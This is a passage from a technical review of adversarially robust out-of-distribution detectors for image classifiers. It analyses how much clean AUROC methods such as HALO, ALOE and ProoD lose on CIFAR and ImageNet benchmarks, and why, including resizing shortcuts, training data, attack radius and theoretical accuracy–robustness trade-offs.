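| TinyImageNet (near) | 99.97 | 78.45 (−21.5) | 86.31 (−13.7) | 90.68 (−9.3) |
| SVHN (far) | 99.68 | 79.84 (−19.8) | 86.59 (−13.1) | 94.59 (−5.1) |
| Textures (far) | 96.58 | 76.55 (−20.0) | 89.85 (−6.7) | 96.06 (−0.5) |
| Places365 (far) | 93.18 | 79.59 (−13.6) | 85.45 (−7.7) | 89.65 (−3.5) |
| MNIST (far) | 99.35 | 70.76 (−28.6) | 99.57 (+0.2) | 92.33 (−7.0) |

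Every detector scores lowest on CIFAR-100 except ALOE, which does worse on MNIST. But CIFAR-100 is also the hardest set for outlier exposure, so a robust detector's low score there does not imply a large loss relative to outlier exposure. ALOE's loss on CIFAR-100 is its second smallest, and ATD loses more on SVHN than on CIFAR-100.

HALO fits the expectation better, losing an average of 8.2 points on the two near sets and 4.0 on the four far ones. The exception is MNIST, where it loses almost as much as on CIFAR-100, but results on MNIST are unreliable. Lyons Keenan and colleagues left MNIST out of their experiments with CIFAR-100 as the ID set because its scores varied so much between training runs.

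FPR95 gives a different ranking. Outlier exposure accepts 36.9% of CIFAR-100 images at the usual threshold, and ALOE accepts 67.3%. This 30-point increase is ALOE's smallest on any of the six sets. On house numbers, the share rises from 1.2% to 48.0%. HALO's FPR95 rises by 20 points on CIFAR-100, 18 on house numbers and 41 on MNIST. Near outliers are still the greater practical problem for HALO, which accepts a larger share of images from CIFAR-100 (57.3%) than from any other set, but robust training causes only about a third of its CIFAR-100 errors.

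With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, the robust detectors lose less clean AUROC on near outliers from CIFAR-10 than on most far outliers. HALO's clean AUROC is 5.5 points below that of outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, 6.3 on Textures and 17.9 on SVHN. The corresponding gaps for ALOE are 9.4, 23.0 and 21.9 points.

Results for other methods are mixed. AROS lost more on house numbers than on near outliers, as did RATIO's CIFAR-10 network. The retrained CIFAR-10 version of ATOM lost more on near outliers than on house numbers, and still more on classrooms.

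### Why far outliers suffer too

One reason is that AUROC has less room to fall when the baseline is weak. Outlier exposure separates CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 73.6%, and random guessing would score 50%, so the loss can hardly exceed 24 points, compared with 49 on house numbers.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, found a similar effect on a larger scale. They tested 21 detection scores on 56 ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s, using eight outlier sets. Some of the networks were adversarially trained, but none were trained to detect outliers. AUROCs varied less across networks and scores on near outliers than on extreme ones such as handwritten digits. The type of outlier explained 34% of the variance in AUROC, and the match between network and score explained 21%. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near outliers, the share explained by the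 match rose to 33%. Near outliers thus partly hide differences between detectors, because all the detectors struggle with them.

Another reason is that AUROC depends on the ID images as well as the outliers. Robust training makes a classifier misclassify more ID images, and the classifier tends to be less confident about those images. With maximum softmax probability as the score, Krumpl and colleagues measured an AUROC of 90.7% for correctly classified ID images against outliers, but only 67.7% for misclassified ones. If the same 23-point gap applied to CIFAR-10, a drop in accuracy from 95% to 84% would lower AUROC by about 2.5 points on average, whether the outliers were near or far. That is nearly half of HALO's average loss of 5.4 points. The estimate is rough because the gap was measured on ImageNet networks and HALO uses a different score.

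This part of the loss depends on the detection score. GRAM, which uses feature statistics from many layers, had an AUROC of 89.7% for both groups of ID images. However, switching to a feature-based score does not always help a robust network, as HALO's results with RMDS showed.

The number of ID classes seems to matter mainly for near outliers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained HALO on the first 25, 50, 75 or all 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Between 25 and 100 classes, clean AUROC fell from 74.1% to 68.2% against CIFAR-10 but rose from 80.0% to 81.5% against SVHN. A larger set of classes probably includes more that resemble a CIFAR-10 class. Lyons Keenan and colleagues consider these changes too small to explain why robust detection works much worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. They did not train an outlier-exposure network on each subset, so the clean detection cost may have stayed the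 same as the task became harder.

### How the training outliers move the baseline

The drop in clean performance is the difference between a robust detector and its baseline, and the choice of training outliers affects both networks. Meinke and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 architecture with outlier exposure twice, once on OpenImages and once on 80 Million Tiny Images. The table gives the clean AUROC of these baselines and of ProoD.

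| ID set and test outliers | Training outliers | Outlier exposure (%) | ProoD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | OpenImages | 91.1 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 96.1 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | OpenImages | 77.4 | 76.6 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 83.9 | 80.5 |

The web images raise the baseline by 5.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.5 on CIFAR-100. Comparing a robust detector with a baseline trained on different images can therefore hide a loss or suggest one that isn't there. The original CIFAR-10 version of ACET, trained on the web images, had a clean AUROC of 91.2% against CIFAR-100. That is 4.9 points below the baseline trained on the same images, but 0.1 above the one trained on OpenImages.

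Even against a matched baseline, ProoD's loss on near outliers depends on which images both networks use. When both switch from OpenImages to the web images, the loss falls from 1.3 to 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 but rises from 0.8 to 3.4 points on CIFAR-100. The rise on CIFAR-100 may partly come from ProoD's bias shift, which was 5 with OpenImages and 1 with the web images.

The baseline depends on more than the training outliers. Among other detectors trained on the web images, RATIO's outlier-exposure baseline reached an AUROC of 91.4% against CIFAR-100, while an energy-based detector, which uses a different training loss and score, reached 93.8%. A difference of a few points between two papers' results may therefore come from their baselines alone.

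Training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images have an advantage for this test. Both CIFAR sets are labelled subsets of that collection, so the training outliers, the ID images and the near test outliers share a source and were reduced to 32 by 32 pixels in the same way. A network can therefore only separate them by their content. OpenImages photographs come from a different source, and Meinke and colleagues had to shrink them first.

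### Near-perfect baselines

Outlier exposure improves detection very unevenly after training on OpenImages. The next table compares the clean AUROC of two networks from Meinke and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained without outliers and an outlier-exposure network.

| Test outliers | CIFAR-10 as ID set, without / with training outliers (%) | CIFAR-100 as ID set, without / with training outliers (%) |
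|---|---|---|
| OpenImages, held out | 84.0 / 99.7 | 75.5 / 99.6 |
| Places365 | 89.5 / 99.9 | 75.7 / 99.7 |
| LSUN classrooms | 93.1 / 100.0 | 76.4 / 100.0 |
| Textures | 92.0 / 99.9 | 77.5 / 99.0 |
| LSUN, older shrunken version | 95.0 / 97.4 | 78.9 / 88.2 |
| SVHN | 93.8 / 97.3 | 81.9 / 92.3 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 91.1 / 93.6 | 79.7 / 80.2 |
| The other CIFAR set | 90.0 / 91.1 | 77.7 / 77.4 |

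Scores are almost perfect on the first four sets, which consist of larger photographs shrunk to CIFAR's size. On the last two, whose images share CIFAR's source and size, training on outliers helps little or not at all. OpenImages is the hardest set for the network trained without outliers but one of the easiest for the one trained with them.

#### How resizing could give an image away

When a program shrinks a photograph from 256 to 32 pixels across, each new pixel replaces a block of 64 old ones. Some methods set the new pixel to the average of the whole block. Others use only the four pixels nearest the block's centre, which is faster but leaves edges jagged and keeps more of the fine grain.

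Suppose camera noise gives each original pixel an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging 64 pixels reduces this to about 0.006, whereas averaging four reduces it only to 0.025. A person would hardly notice the difference, but a network receives thousands of pixels per image and can learn to detect it. If one program processed all the training outliers and another processed all the ID images, the difference in noise separates the two sets perfectly, whatever the photographs show.

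Such a shortcut would also work on any test outliers that went through the same program. A detector could score near 100% on photographs from Places365 and LSUN because their processing resembles that of the training outliers. Images from 80 Million Tiny Images carry the same traces as the ID images, so the shortcut would not help detect them.

Adversarial training could remove the shortcut, because the attack may change each pixel by up to 8/255, or 0.031. That is enough to hide a grain of 0.025 on most pixels, or to add a similar grain to a smooth image. A network trained against such attacks has to rely on larger features. Its clean AUROC would fall on exactly the sets where the baseline had used the shortcut, even if the network recognised the content as well as the baseline did.

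#### Evidence for and against

This explanation is still a hypothesis, but some results fit it. In the HALO comparison, outlier exposure scored almost perfectly on TinyImageNet, where the training outliers were also shrunken ImageNet photographs. The same network scored 93.2% on Places365, where it lacked this advantage. The network that Meinke and colleagues trained on OpenImages scored 99.9% there.

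HALO and ATD also have their largest losses on TinyImageNet, with either CIFAR set as the ID set. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a baseline near 100% leaves the most room for a loss. SVHN is a fairer comparison, since its baseline is almost as high but its images come from a different source. Across ALOE, ATD and HALO and both ID sets, the loss on TinyImageNet exceeds the loss on SVHN by 0.6 to 8.6 points. Even this excess could have another cause, since near outliers may be harder for robust networks anyway.

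ACET and ATOM give mixed evidence. The retrained CIFAR-10 versions did poorly even on held-out OpenImages photographs, which could be due to failed training or a lost shortcut. Yet both networks scored 100.0% on the older shrunken version of LSUN and on iSUN, a similar set of scenes, and their AUROCs on these two sets stayed between 91% and 99% under a strong attack at a radius of 0.01. If they recognised those images by their resizing traces, the traces remained usable after adversarial training and under attack. Some traces may be stronger than others, or these networks may have relied on a different cue.

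Image content could also explain the near-perfect baselines. OpenImages includes many scenes and surfaces, so a network trained on it may have learned what such photographs look like. On Restricted ImageNet, the ID images and training outliers both come from ImageNet, so resizing should not distinguish them. Outlier exposure still raised AUROC on held-out outliers from 91.7% to 98.7%. Training on outliers similar to the test outliers can therefore make detection nearly perfect without resizing traces, at least when the task is to tell nine kinds of animal from everything else.

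The hypothesis would also suggest a different explanation for why ProoD loses little clean performance. Its classifier trains without attacks, so it could keep the shortcut. Its AUROC on held-out OpenImages photographs is 99.8%, but an attack lowers it to 49.7%.

The suspicious TinyImageNet score only slightly affects the overall comparison. Excluding TinyImageNet lowers HALO's average loss on CIFAR-10 from 5.4 to 4.7 points and ALOE's from 20.1 to 19.8. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, HALO's falls from 10.3 to 8.1 points.

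### Outlier sets that contain ID classes

Some test outliers may show objects from the ID classes. For example, a Places365 photograph of an airfield may include an aeroplane, which is one of CIFAR-10's classes. If such images stay in the test set, recognising the aeroplane lowers a detector's score.

Suppose a fraction $c$ of the test outliers really belongs to the ID classes and receives the same scores as ID images. Each of these images ranks below a random ID image half of the time, so the measured AUROC is

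$$A_{\text{measured}}=(1-c)\,A+\frac{c}{2}$$

where $A$ is the AUROC on the genuine outliers. With 10% contamination, a perfect detector scores 95%. If a baseline has a true AUROC of 98% and a robust detector 90%, they measure 93.2% and 86.0%, and the loss shrinks from 8 points to 7.2. Contamination of this kind therefore lowers every score and slightly understates the clean cost.

The formula also provides a check on near-perfect scores. An AUROC of 99.7% is possible only if at most 0.6% of the test outliers score like ID images. OpenImages is a broad collection that includes common animals and vehicles, so some of the held-out photographs may show CIFAR-10 classes. If more than 0.6% do, a network that scores 99.7% must be rejecting some of them for a reason other than the object's class, possibly resizing traces or a difference in framing or background.

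Contaminated training outliers do a different kind of harm by lowering confidence on the ID classes, as with GOOD on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network can reduce this harm by using shortcuts. For example, if it can recognise an outlier photograph of a dog by its grain, it can give that photograph a flat output without becoming less confident about the dogs in CIFAR-10. A robust network that cannot use the grain has to lower its confidence somewhat on both the outlier dogs and the CIFAR-10 dogs.

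### Separating a real loss from a lost shortcut

The most direct test would be to shrink the original TinyImageNet photographs by several methods and measure both networks on each version, so that only the processing differs. Suppose the baseline falls from 99.97% to 94% on a version with unfamiliar traces, while HALO falls only from 90.7% to 90%. HALO would then trail the baseline by 4 points instead of 9.3, and the other 5.3 points would reflect the shortcut.

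Researchers could apply the same idea to ID images by enlarging CIFAR-10 test images and shrinking them again with the program used for the training outliers. A detector that responds only to content should barely distinguish these copies from the originals, with an AUROC near 50%. A much higher AUROC for outlier exposure than for HALO would show that outlier exposure relies more on processing. The copies should stay as sharp as possible, because a detector may reasonably treat a badly blurred image as unusual.

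Neither test shows how well the baseline would do if it had never learned the shortcut. Finding out would require training a new outlier-exposure network with a randomly chosen resizing method for every image, including ID images, so that the traces no longer predict which set an image came from. Training HALO on the same images would then give a clean cost based on content alone. Repeating the comparison with a second outlier collection would show how much the result depends on the first collection.

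Tests that draw ID images and outliers from the same source already avoid most of the resizing problem. In RODEO's split-class tests on the two CIFAR sets, adversarial training still lowered clean AUROC by nearly 5 points. Resizing is also unlikely to explain the losses of 7.2 points for HALO and 16.9 for ALOE on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, because the images in both sets were shrunk the same way.

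These figures could still understate the losses. A baseline that learned to recognise resized ImageNet photographs may have learned less about content, and so be weaker on CIFAR-100 than it could be. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report 90.6%, which is 5.5 points below the 96.1% that Meinke and colleagues reached with the web images. HALO might also improve with those images, so its loss could be larger or smaller than 7.2 points.

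## Model size, training data and attack strength

Robust detectors also differ in network size, amount of training data and strength of the training attack, and any of these could account for part of their losses in clean accuracy and clean detection. Attack strength has the clearest effect. In a series of ImageNet classifiers, clean accuracy and clean AUROC both fall as the training radius increases. More ID training images probably reduce the losses, although the main test of this also changed the training schedule. The effect of network size on adversarially trained detectors is still unclear, because the only direct test used a certified network.

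### Network size

Meinke and colleagues trained ten versions of ProoD's discriminator, with different widths and five to eight layers. They used CIFAR-10 as the ID set and took training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. Each version trained for 300 passes through the data, and the attack radius rose from 0 to 0.01 over the first 100. Guaranteed AUROC did not increase with the number of trainable weights, either against CIFAR-100 or against the web images, and most differences were small.

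This result applies only to training with interval bounds, which loosen with every added layer. An attack lowered the standard discriminator's AUROC against CIFAR-100 to within 0.7 points of its guarantee, so computing the bounds more precisely could raise the guarantee by at most that much. The main limit is how little the discriminator learns while its bounds stay tight, and making it wider or deeper did not change that within the range tested.

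PGD uses the network's actual outputs on altered images instead of bounds, so depth does not cause the same problem. A larger network may even help, because the network has to give the right output throughout a ball around each image, not just at the image itself. This may be why the small networks of Mądry and colleagues sometimes failed under adversarial training.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for most of their HALO experiments and, for the rest, a PreAct ResNet-18, which has the same depth but applies some operations in a different order. They did not test HALO on larger networks.

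Two earlier results could mean that larger models help, but both have other possible explanations. ACET lost less clean AUROC with a WideResNet than with a DenseNet, but the WideResNet's robustness was tested only against a weak attack. AROS lost little with a very large backbone, but it may be less robust than reported.

A proper test would train HALO and an outlier-exposure baseline at several widths on the same data. Increasing model size would narrow HALO's gap to the baseline on clean data only if HALO improved more than the baseline. The comparison should include FPR95, because the baseline's AUROC has little room to improve.

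### Extra training images

To see how HALO and ATD perform with more ID data, Lyons Keenan and colleagues added 500,000 images that Carmon and colleagues had collected for CIFAR-10 in three steps:

1. Train a classifier on CIFAR-10 and a million random images from 80 Million Tiny Images. It has eleven outputs, ten for the CIFAR-10 classes and one for everything else.
2. Remove near-duplicates of the CIFAR-10 test images from the rest of the web collection, and run the classifier on what remains.
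3. For each CIFAR-10 class, keep the 50,000 images with the highest confidence and use the predicted class as the label.

The resulting images are called pseudo-labelled because a classifier assigned their labels. The table compares networks trained with and without them. All figures are AUROCs in per cent, averaged over the same six outlier sets.

| Method | ID training images | Clean | ID images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
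|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATD | CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 48.9 |
| ATD | CIFAR-10 and extra images | 91.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 | 59.1 |
| HALO | CIFAR-10 | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 61.8 |
| HALO | CIFAR-10 and extra images | 93.3 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 60.8 |

Clean AUROC rose by 2.1 points for HALO and 3.2 for ATD. HALO's AUROC under the two-sided attack fell by a point, but only because it dropped from 77.1% to 69.4% on MNIST. On the other five sets, it rose from 58.8% to 59.1%, while ATD's rose from 39.6% to 51.8%. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that HALO gained less partly because it was already stronger.

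Detection of near outliers also improved. HALO's clean AUROC against CIFAR-100 rose from 83.4% to 86.9%, and ATD's from 80.1% to 84.2%. These gains are larger than one might expect, because some of the extra images may have hurt detection. CIFAR-100 comes from the same web collection as the extra images, and the published procedure removes only near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images. If the classifier confidently labelled a pickup truck as a truck, that image entered the training set as an ID example.

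#### What else changed

Along with adding images, Lyons Keenan and colleagues increased training from 50 passes through the data to 400, the batch size from 128 ID images to 1,024, and the maximum learning rate from 0.21 to 0.4. They also switched the network to a PreAct ResNet-18 and used weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with a running average of those from earlier steps. Any of these changes could have raised clean AUROC even without the extra images. Training HALO on the old images with these changes would separate their effect from that of the extra images.

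The test also lacks a matched baseline, because Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not retrain the outlier-exposure network with the new data and schedule. If retraining did not improve that network, it would still average 96.6%, and HALO would trail it by 3.3 points on clean detection, down from 5.4. If it reached 100%, the gap would widen to 6.7 points. The results therefore show that HALO's clean detection improved, but not that robustness now reduces clean detection by less.

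Pseudo-labelled web images help explain why ATD did much better in its original paper than in the HALO comparison. According to Lyons Keenan and colleagues, the original ATD's robust classifier had trained on such images. They removed that advantage in their main comparison. Restoring it brought ATD's two-sided AUROC about halfway back to the original figure, although the outlier sets differ.

### Generated images

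Robust classifiers can also learn from generated images. Meinke and colleagues attached ProoD's discriminator to a robust ResNet-18 that had been trained with such images. They took this classifier from RobustBench, a public benchmark that compares robust classifiers under standard attacks. The HAT network of Lyons Keenan and colleagues is also a ResNet-18, but it was trained with a different recipe and no additional images. The RobustBench classifier was 3.7 points more accurate than the HAT network on clean images and 10.9 points more accurate under attack. Its clean accuracy was still 7.7 points below that of the ordinary ResNet-18 of Meinke and colleagues.

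The RobustBench classifier is also a surprisingly good detector. The next table compares its clean AUROC with that of three networks from Lyons Keenan and colleagues, all with CIFAR-10 as the ID set.

| Network | Extra ID images | Training outliers | CIFAR-100 (%) | SVHN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | None | None | 71.7 | 80.1 |
| RobustBench ResNet-18 | Generated | None | 82.7 | 90.0 |
| HALO | None | Small ImageNet photographs | 83.4 | 94.6 |
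| HALO | Pseudo-labelled | Small ImageNet photographs | 86.9 | 97.5 |

The RobustBench classifier, trained without outliers, scores within a point of standard HALO on near outliers and 11 points above TRADES. A stronger robust classifier may therefore help near-outlier detection about as much as outlier training does. The comparison is approximate because the detection scores and training recipes differ, and because Meinke and colleagues used a sample of 1,000 outliers from each set.

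Here too, the RobustBench classifier was worse at clean detection than the same ordinary ResNet-18, although it was trained on more images. Its clean AUROC was 7.3 points lower against CIFAR-100 and 3.8 points lower against SVHN.

More data could further reduce the loss of clean accuracy and clean detection performance if a larger network can make use of it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues mention diffusion models as a newer source of training images for robust classifiers, citing 2023 work by Wang and colleagues. AROS used a very large network without extra ID images, and HALO used half a million extra images with only an 18-layer network, so neither result shows how a detector would perform with both a very large network and extra images.

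### Harder ID sets

Robust detection works much worse when the ID classes are harder to learn. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet, SVHN, Textures and Places365 as test outliers. The table gives average AUROCs over these five sets, in per cent.

| Method | Clean | ID images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 87.9 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
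| ATOM | 66.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TRADES | 66.3 | 47.3 | 48.7 | 32.4 |
| ALOE | 68.4 | 45.6 | 47.2 | 27.9 |
| OSAD | 62.7 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 28.5 |
| ATD | 66.9 | 43.2 | 47.2 | 27.7 |
| HALO | 77.6 | 52.3 | 52.3 | 30.3 |

HALO loses 10.3 points on clean data, nearly twice as much as on CIFAR-10, and gains much less robustness. ALOE loses 19.6 points, about the same as the 20.1 it loses on CIFAR-10. Under the two-sided attack, every method does worse than chance on all five sets.

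ATOM loses 21.9 points of clean AUROC here and gains no robustness, although it lost no clean AUROC on CIFAR-10. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used ATOM's public code and settings, so the settings may not suit the new training outliers.

HALO also loses more accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. In a separate set of three runs, it correctly classified 60.5% of clean CIFAR-100 images and 22.8% under attack. Its clean accuracy is 16.7 points below that of the ResNet-18 that Meinke and colleagues trained with outlier exposure, compared with a gap of 10.7 points on CIFAR-10, though both comparisons are rough.

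Training with outliers helps less on this task than on CIFAR-10. With $\beta$ fixed at 3, adding HALO's outlier terms to TRADES raised average clean AUROC from 69.5% to 77.2% but lowered two-sided AUROC from 30.0% to 26.7%. On CIFAR-10, the same addition raised both measures by more than 12 points. Adding the helper term and lowering $\beta$ to 2.5 brought two-sided AUROC back to 30.1% and left clean AUROC unchanged.

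#### TinyImageNet at a smaller radius

Lyons Keenan and colleagues then used the 200-class TinyImageNet as the ID set. They shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels and reduced the attack radius to 2/255 in both training and testing, because the task was harder. HALO had the highest clean AUROC, averaging 66.3% over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, Textures and Places365, and TRADES was next at 64.7%. ATD, ALOE and OSAD averaged between 56% and 58%. On unaltered near-outliers, ATD did slightly worse than chance on CIFAR-10, as did OSAD on CIFAR-100.

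Under the two-sided attack, OSAD had the highest average at 42.6%, ahead of HALO at 38.2%. Only OSAD exceeded 50% on any set, with 54.3% on SVHN. Robust detection therefore still did not work well with a radius a quarter as large. The experiment includes no outlier-exposure network, so part of the low clean AUROC may come from the difficulty of the task.

#### Classes or images per class

Reducing the number of classes closes only a small part of the gap between CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. Using only the first 25 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes raised HALO's two-sided AUROC from 30.3% to 35.9%, still far below its average on CIFAR-10. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that dataset size or image diversity may matter more.

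CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10. Restricting it to 25 classes keeps 500 images per class but cuts the training set to 12,500 images. The experiment therefore does not rule out a shortage of data as the main cause. Training HALO on 500 images from each CIFAR-10 class would test this. If clean and attacked AUROC fell towards the CIFAR-100 values, more data per class would be the obvious remedy.

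### The attack radius

Comparisons between detectors rarely isolate the effect of the training radius, because other conditions usually change with it, as they did between the tests of ALOE at 1/255 and 8/255.

The 56 ImageNet classifiers tested by Krumpl and colleagues allow a much better-controlled comparison. Fifteen of them come from the same family of adversarial training runs, including one trained with an attack radius of zero, which serves as an ordinary baseline. The table shows this baseline and the five networks trained with a limit on how much the attack could change each pixel value. The AUROC and FPR95 values are the means Krumpl and colleagues list for each network on unattacked images.

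| Training radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean AUROC (%) | Clean FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9 | 88.9 | 42.3 |
| 0.5/255 | 73.8 | 87.3 | 48.4 |
| 1/255 | 72.1 | 85.9 | 53.0 |
| 2/255 | 69.1 | 83.4 | 59.0 |
| 4/255 | 63.9 | 80.3 | 65.5 |
| 8/255 | 54.6 | 70.6 | 73.2 |

Each increase in radius lowers both accuracy and clean AUROC. At 1/255 the network loses 3.8 points of accuracy and 3.0 of AUROC, and at 8/255 it loses 21.4 and 18.3. AUROC falls by roughly 0.7 to 0.9 points for every point of accuracy lost. FPR95 rises quickly even at small radii, by 6 points at 0.5/255 and 11 at 1/255.

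The networks with a Euclidean limit followed a similar pattern. Radii up to 0.1 had almost no effect on AUROC. At a radius of 3, accuracy was 62.9% and AUROC was 79.9%, close to the values for 4/255. Clean detection in these networks therefore depends more on how much accuracy they lost than on how the size of the attack is measured.

This is strong evidence that the radius itself causes much of the clean loss, because the architecture and training images stay the same. But none of these networks were trained on outliers, so the loss may be a different size for HALO or ALOE. Training on outliers recovered much of the loss for TRADES on CIFAR-10, and it might do the same on ImageNet.

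The radius is therefore one of the main choices a user has to make. In this series, reducing it from 8/255 to 4/255 roughly halves both losses. If a system's realistic attackers can make only very small changes, training at 8/255 would sacrifice clean performance unnecessarily. But training at a small radius may give little protection against larger changes, as with ATOM's CIFAR-100 network.

### Whether accuracy predicts detection

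One argument for HALO's helper term is the strong correlation that Vaze and colleagues found in 2022 between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its ability to recognise unknown ones. However, Krumpl and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy and AUROC across all 56 networks, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.04, where 1 means that the two rankings agree completely.

The relationship changes direction at 76.2% accuracy, the level of the original ResNet-50, with a coefficient of 0.38 up to that point and −0.08 above it. Most networks in the lower range are adversarially trained. The upper range contains networks trained with newer recipes that raise accuracy, for example by blending training images or pasting part of one into another. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularisation of this kind compresses the internal features and narrows the range of the raw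 outputs, so ID images and outliers overlap more.

CutMix, which pastes parts of one image into another, raised accuracy to 78.6%, but the network's mean clean AUROC was only 79.7%. The network adversarially trained at 4/255 had a slightly higher clean AUROC, at 80.3%, although it was almost 15 points less accurate. A robust detector could therefore appear to lose no clean detection performance if the baseline used CutMix and the robust network did not.

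#### Why the coefficients look so weak

The coefficient of 0.38 for networks below 76.2% seems low, given how regularly AUROC falls in the table above. Krumpl and colleagues probably computed it from individual results instead of one average per network. They report a coefficient of 0.04 as highly significant, which is possible only with thousands of data points. There are only 56 network averages, but 56 networks, 21 scores and eight outlier sets give 9,408 individual results.

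Pooling individual results hides a consistent difference between networks. Suppose an accurate network has AUROCs of 70% on near outliers and 95% on handwritten digits, while a less accurate one has 65% and 90%. The accurate network is better on both sets, but the Spearman coefficient for the four results is only 0.45, because AUROC varies more between the sets than between the networks. Ranking the networks by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by the average AUROCs in the table.

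The findings of Vaze and colleagues and of Krumpl and colleagues therefore conflict less than they appear to from the coefficients. Vaze and colleagues compared different architectures, so larger and better networks may have improved both measures, whereas Krumpl and colleagues varied only the training. Robust networks are usually less accurate than an ordinary baseline, and the two studies agree in that range.

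Agreement in that range does not show that accuracy causes good detection, because adversarial training could lower both independently. HALO's outlier terms also improved detection much more than accuracy. The relationship also depends on the detection score. Krumpl and colleagues found that AUROC rose steeply with accuracy for maximum softmax probability and for GEN, the score used with HALO, but only modestly for scores based on distances between features.

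### Making the training attack less disruptive

At a fixed radius, the attack method and the optimiser may also affect the loss of clean performance. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* attributes part of the difficulty to a sharp loss landscape, in which a small change to the network's weights can raise the training loss considerably. On this account, adversarial training sharpens the landscape, so the network converges poorly and its features separate ID images from outliers less well.

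SaGD, the paper's method, addresses this in two ways. Its optimiser searches for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, which makes the final network less sensitive to small weight changes. Its training attack, Jitter, adds random noise to the attack's objective and reduces the change to an image once the attack has succeeded. This is meant to avoid training on images moved further from normal ID images than necessary. HAT's helper examples serve a related purpose.

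Averaged over clean images and five kinds of attack, SaGD's reported AUROC was 7.5 points higher than ATD's with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and 10.2 points higher with CIFAR-100. Its FPR95 was 14.9 and 17.7 points lower, respectively. SaGD also uses a different feature space and no training outliers, so these gains can't be attributed to the attack or the optimiser alone. SaGD also had a lower FPR95 than ATD on clean images, which suggests that some of ATD's clean loss is avoidable.

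### Computing time

A ten-step attack adds ten forward and backward passes before each weight update. Adversarial training on every image therefore takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training for the same number of epochs. The extra data and longer schedule raise HALO's training time on one H100 GPU from 75 minutes to about 23 hours.

Training time rises quickly with image size. Meinke and colleagues needed about 15 hours on four V100 GPUs to train ProoD's classifier on full-size images from Restricted ImageNet, without attacking any images. A ten-step attack on every image would extend this to about a week. Testing whether larger networks and more data reduce the loss in clean accuracy and detection therefore takes a lot of compute, especially if each setting needs several runs and a matched baseline.

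Training the robust detector for the same number of passes over the data as the baseline also gives it far more computation. This is reasonable for isolating the effect of robustness, but a user with a fixed computing budget could instead use that computation to train a larger ordinary network, or to train an ordinary network for much longer. If doing so improves the ordinary detector, the loss in clean performance is larger at equal computation than at an equal number of passes.

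## Whether the trade-off is unavoidable in theory

More data and better training may reduce the loss of clean performance that comes with robustness, but they cannot remove it if part of an ordinary network's performance comes from features that an attacker can reverse. Researchers have proved that this trade-off exists for some kinds of data and that a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier is possible for others. The main results concern classification, but simple examples show how both cases carry over to detection.

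### Weak features that an attacker can reverse

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known argument that the trade-off is inherent. It uses artificial data with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. One strong feature equals $y$ in 95% of cases and $-y$ in the other 5%. Each of $d$ weak features is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

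Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta$ is 0.03. A single weak feature gives the right class only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can move that mean from 0.03 to −0.03, which reduces the accuracy to 0.1%. The same attack hardly affects the strong feature, whose two values are 2 apart, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

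Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this conflict when the attack radius is at least $2\eta$. Accuracy under attack is at most 19% if clean accuracy is 99%, and at most 76% if clean accuracy is 96%.

The limit follows from the 5% of cases in which the strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must get at least four-fifths of these cases right, so it must usually follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. In the other 95% of cases, the attack makes the weak features wrong, which creates the same disagreement. The classifier still follows them at least four-fifths of the time, so it is right in at most a fifth of that 95%, or 19% of all cases.

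This limit applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution, so more training data cannot raise it. The theorem covers only data with this structure, but some later papers treat the trade-off as a general law. *FrameShield* (2025), which introduces a robust anomaly detector for video, describes it as intrinsic to robust optimisation. The paper cites Tsipras and colleagues, and a ResNet-50 whose clean ImageNet accuracy was 75.8% with standard training and 65.8% with robust training. The ResNet-50 result shows only that existing training methods lose accuracy.

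### Classes that lie far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply that real image classes are too far apart for the trade-off to be inherent. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, which is also how the attack radius is measured. For each dataset, they searched for the two closest images from different classes.

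| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

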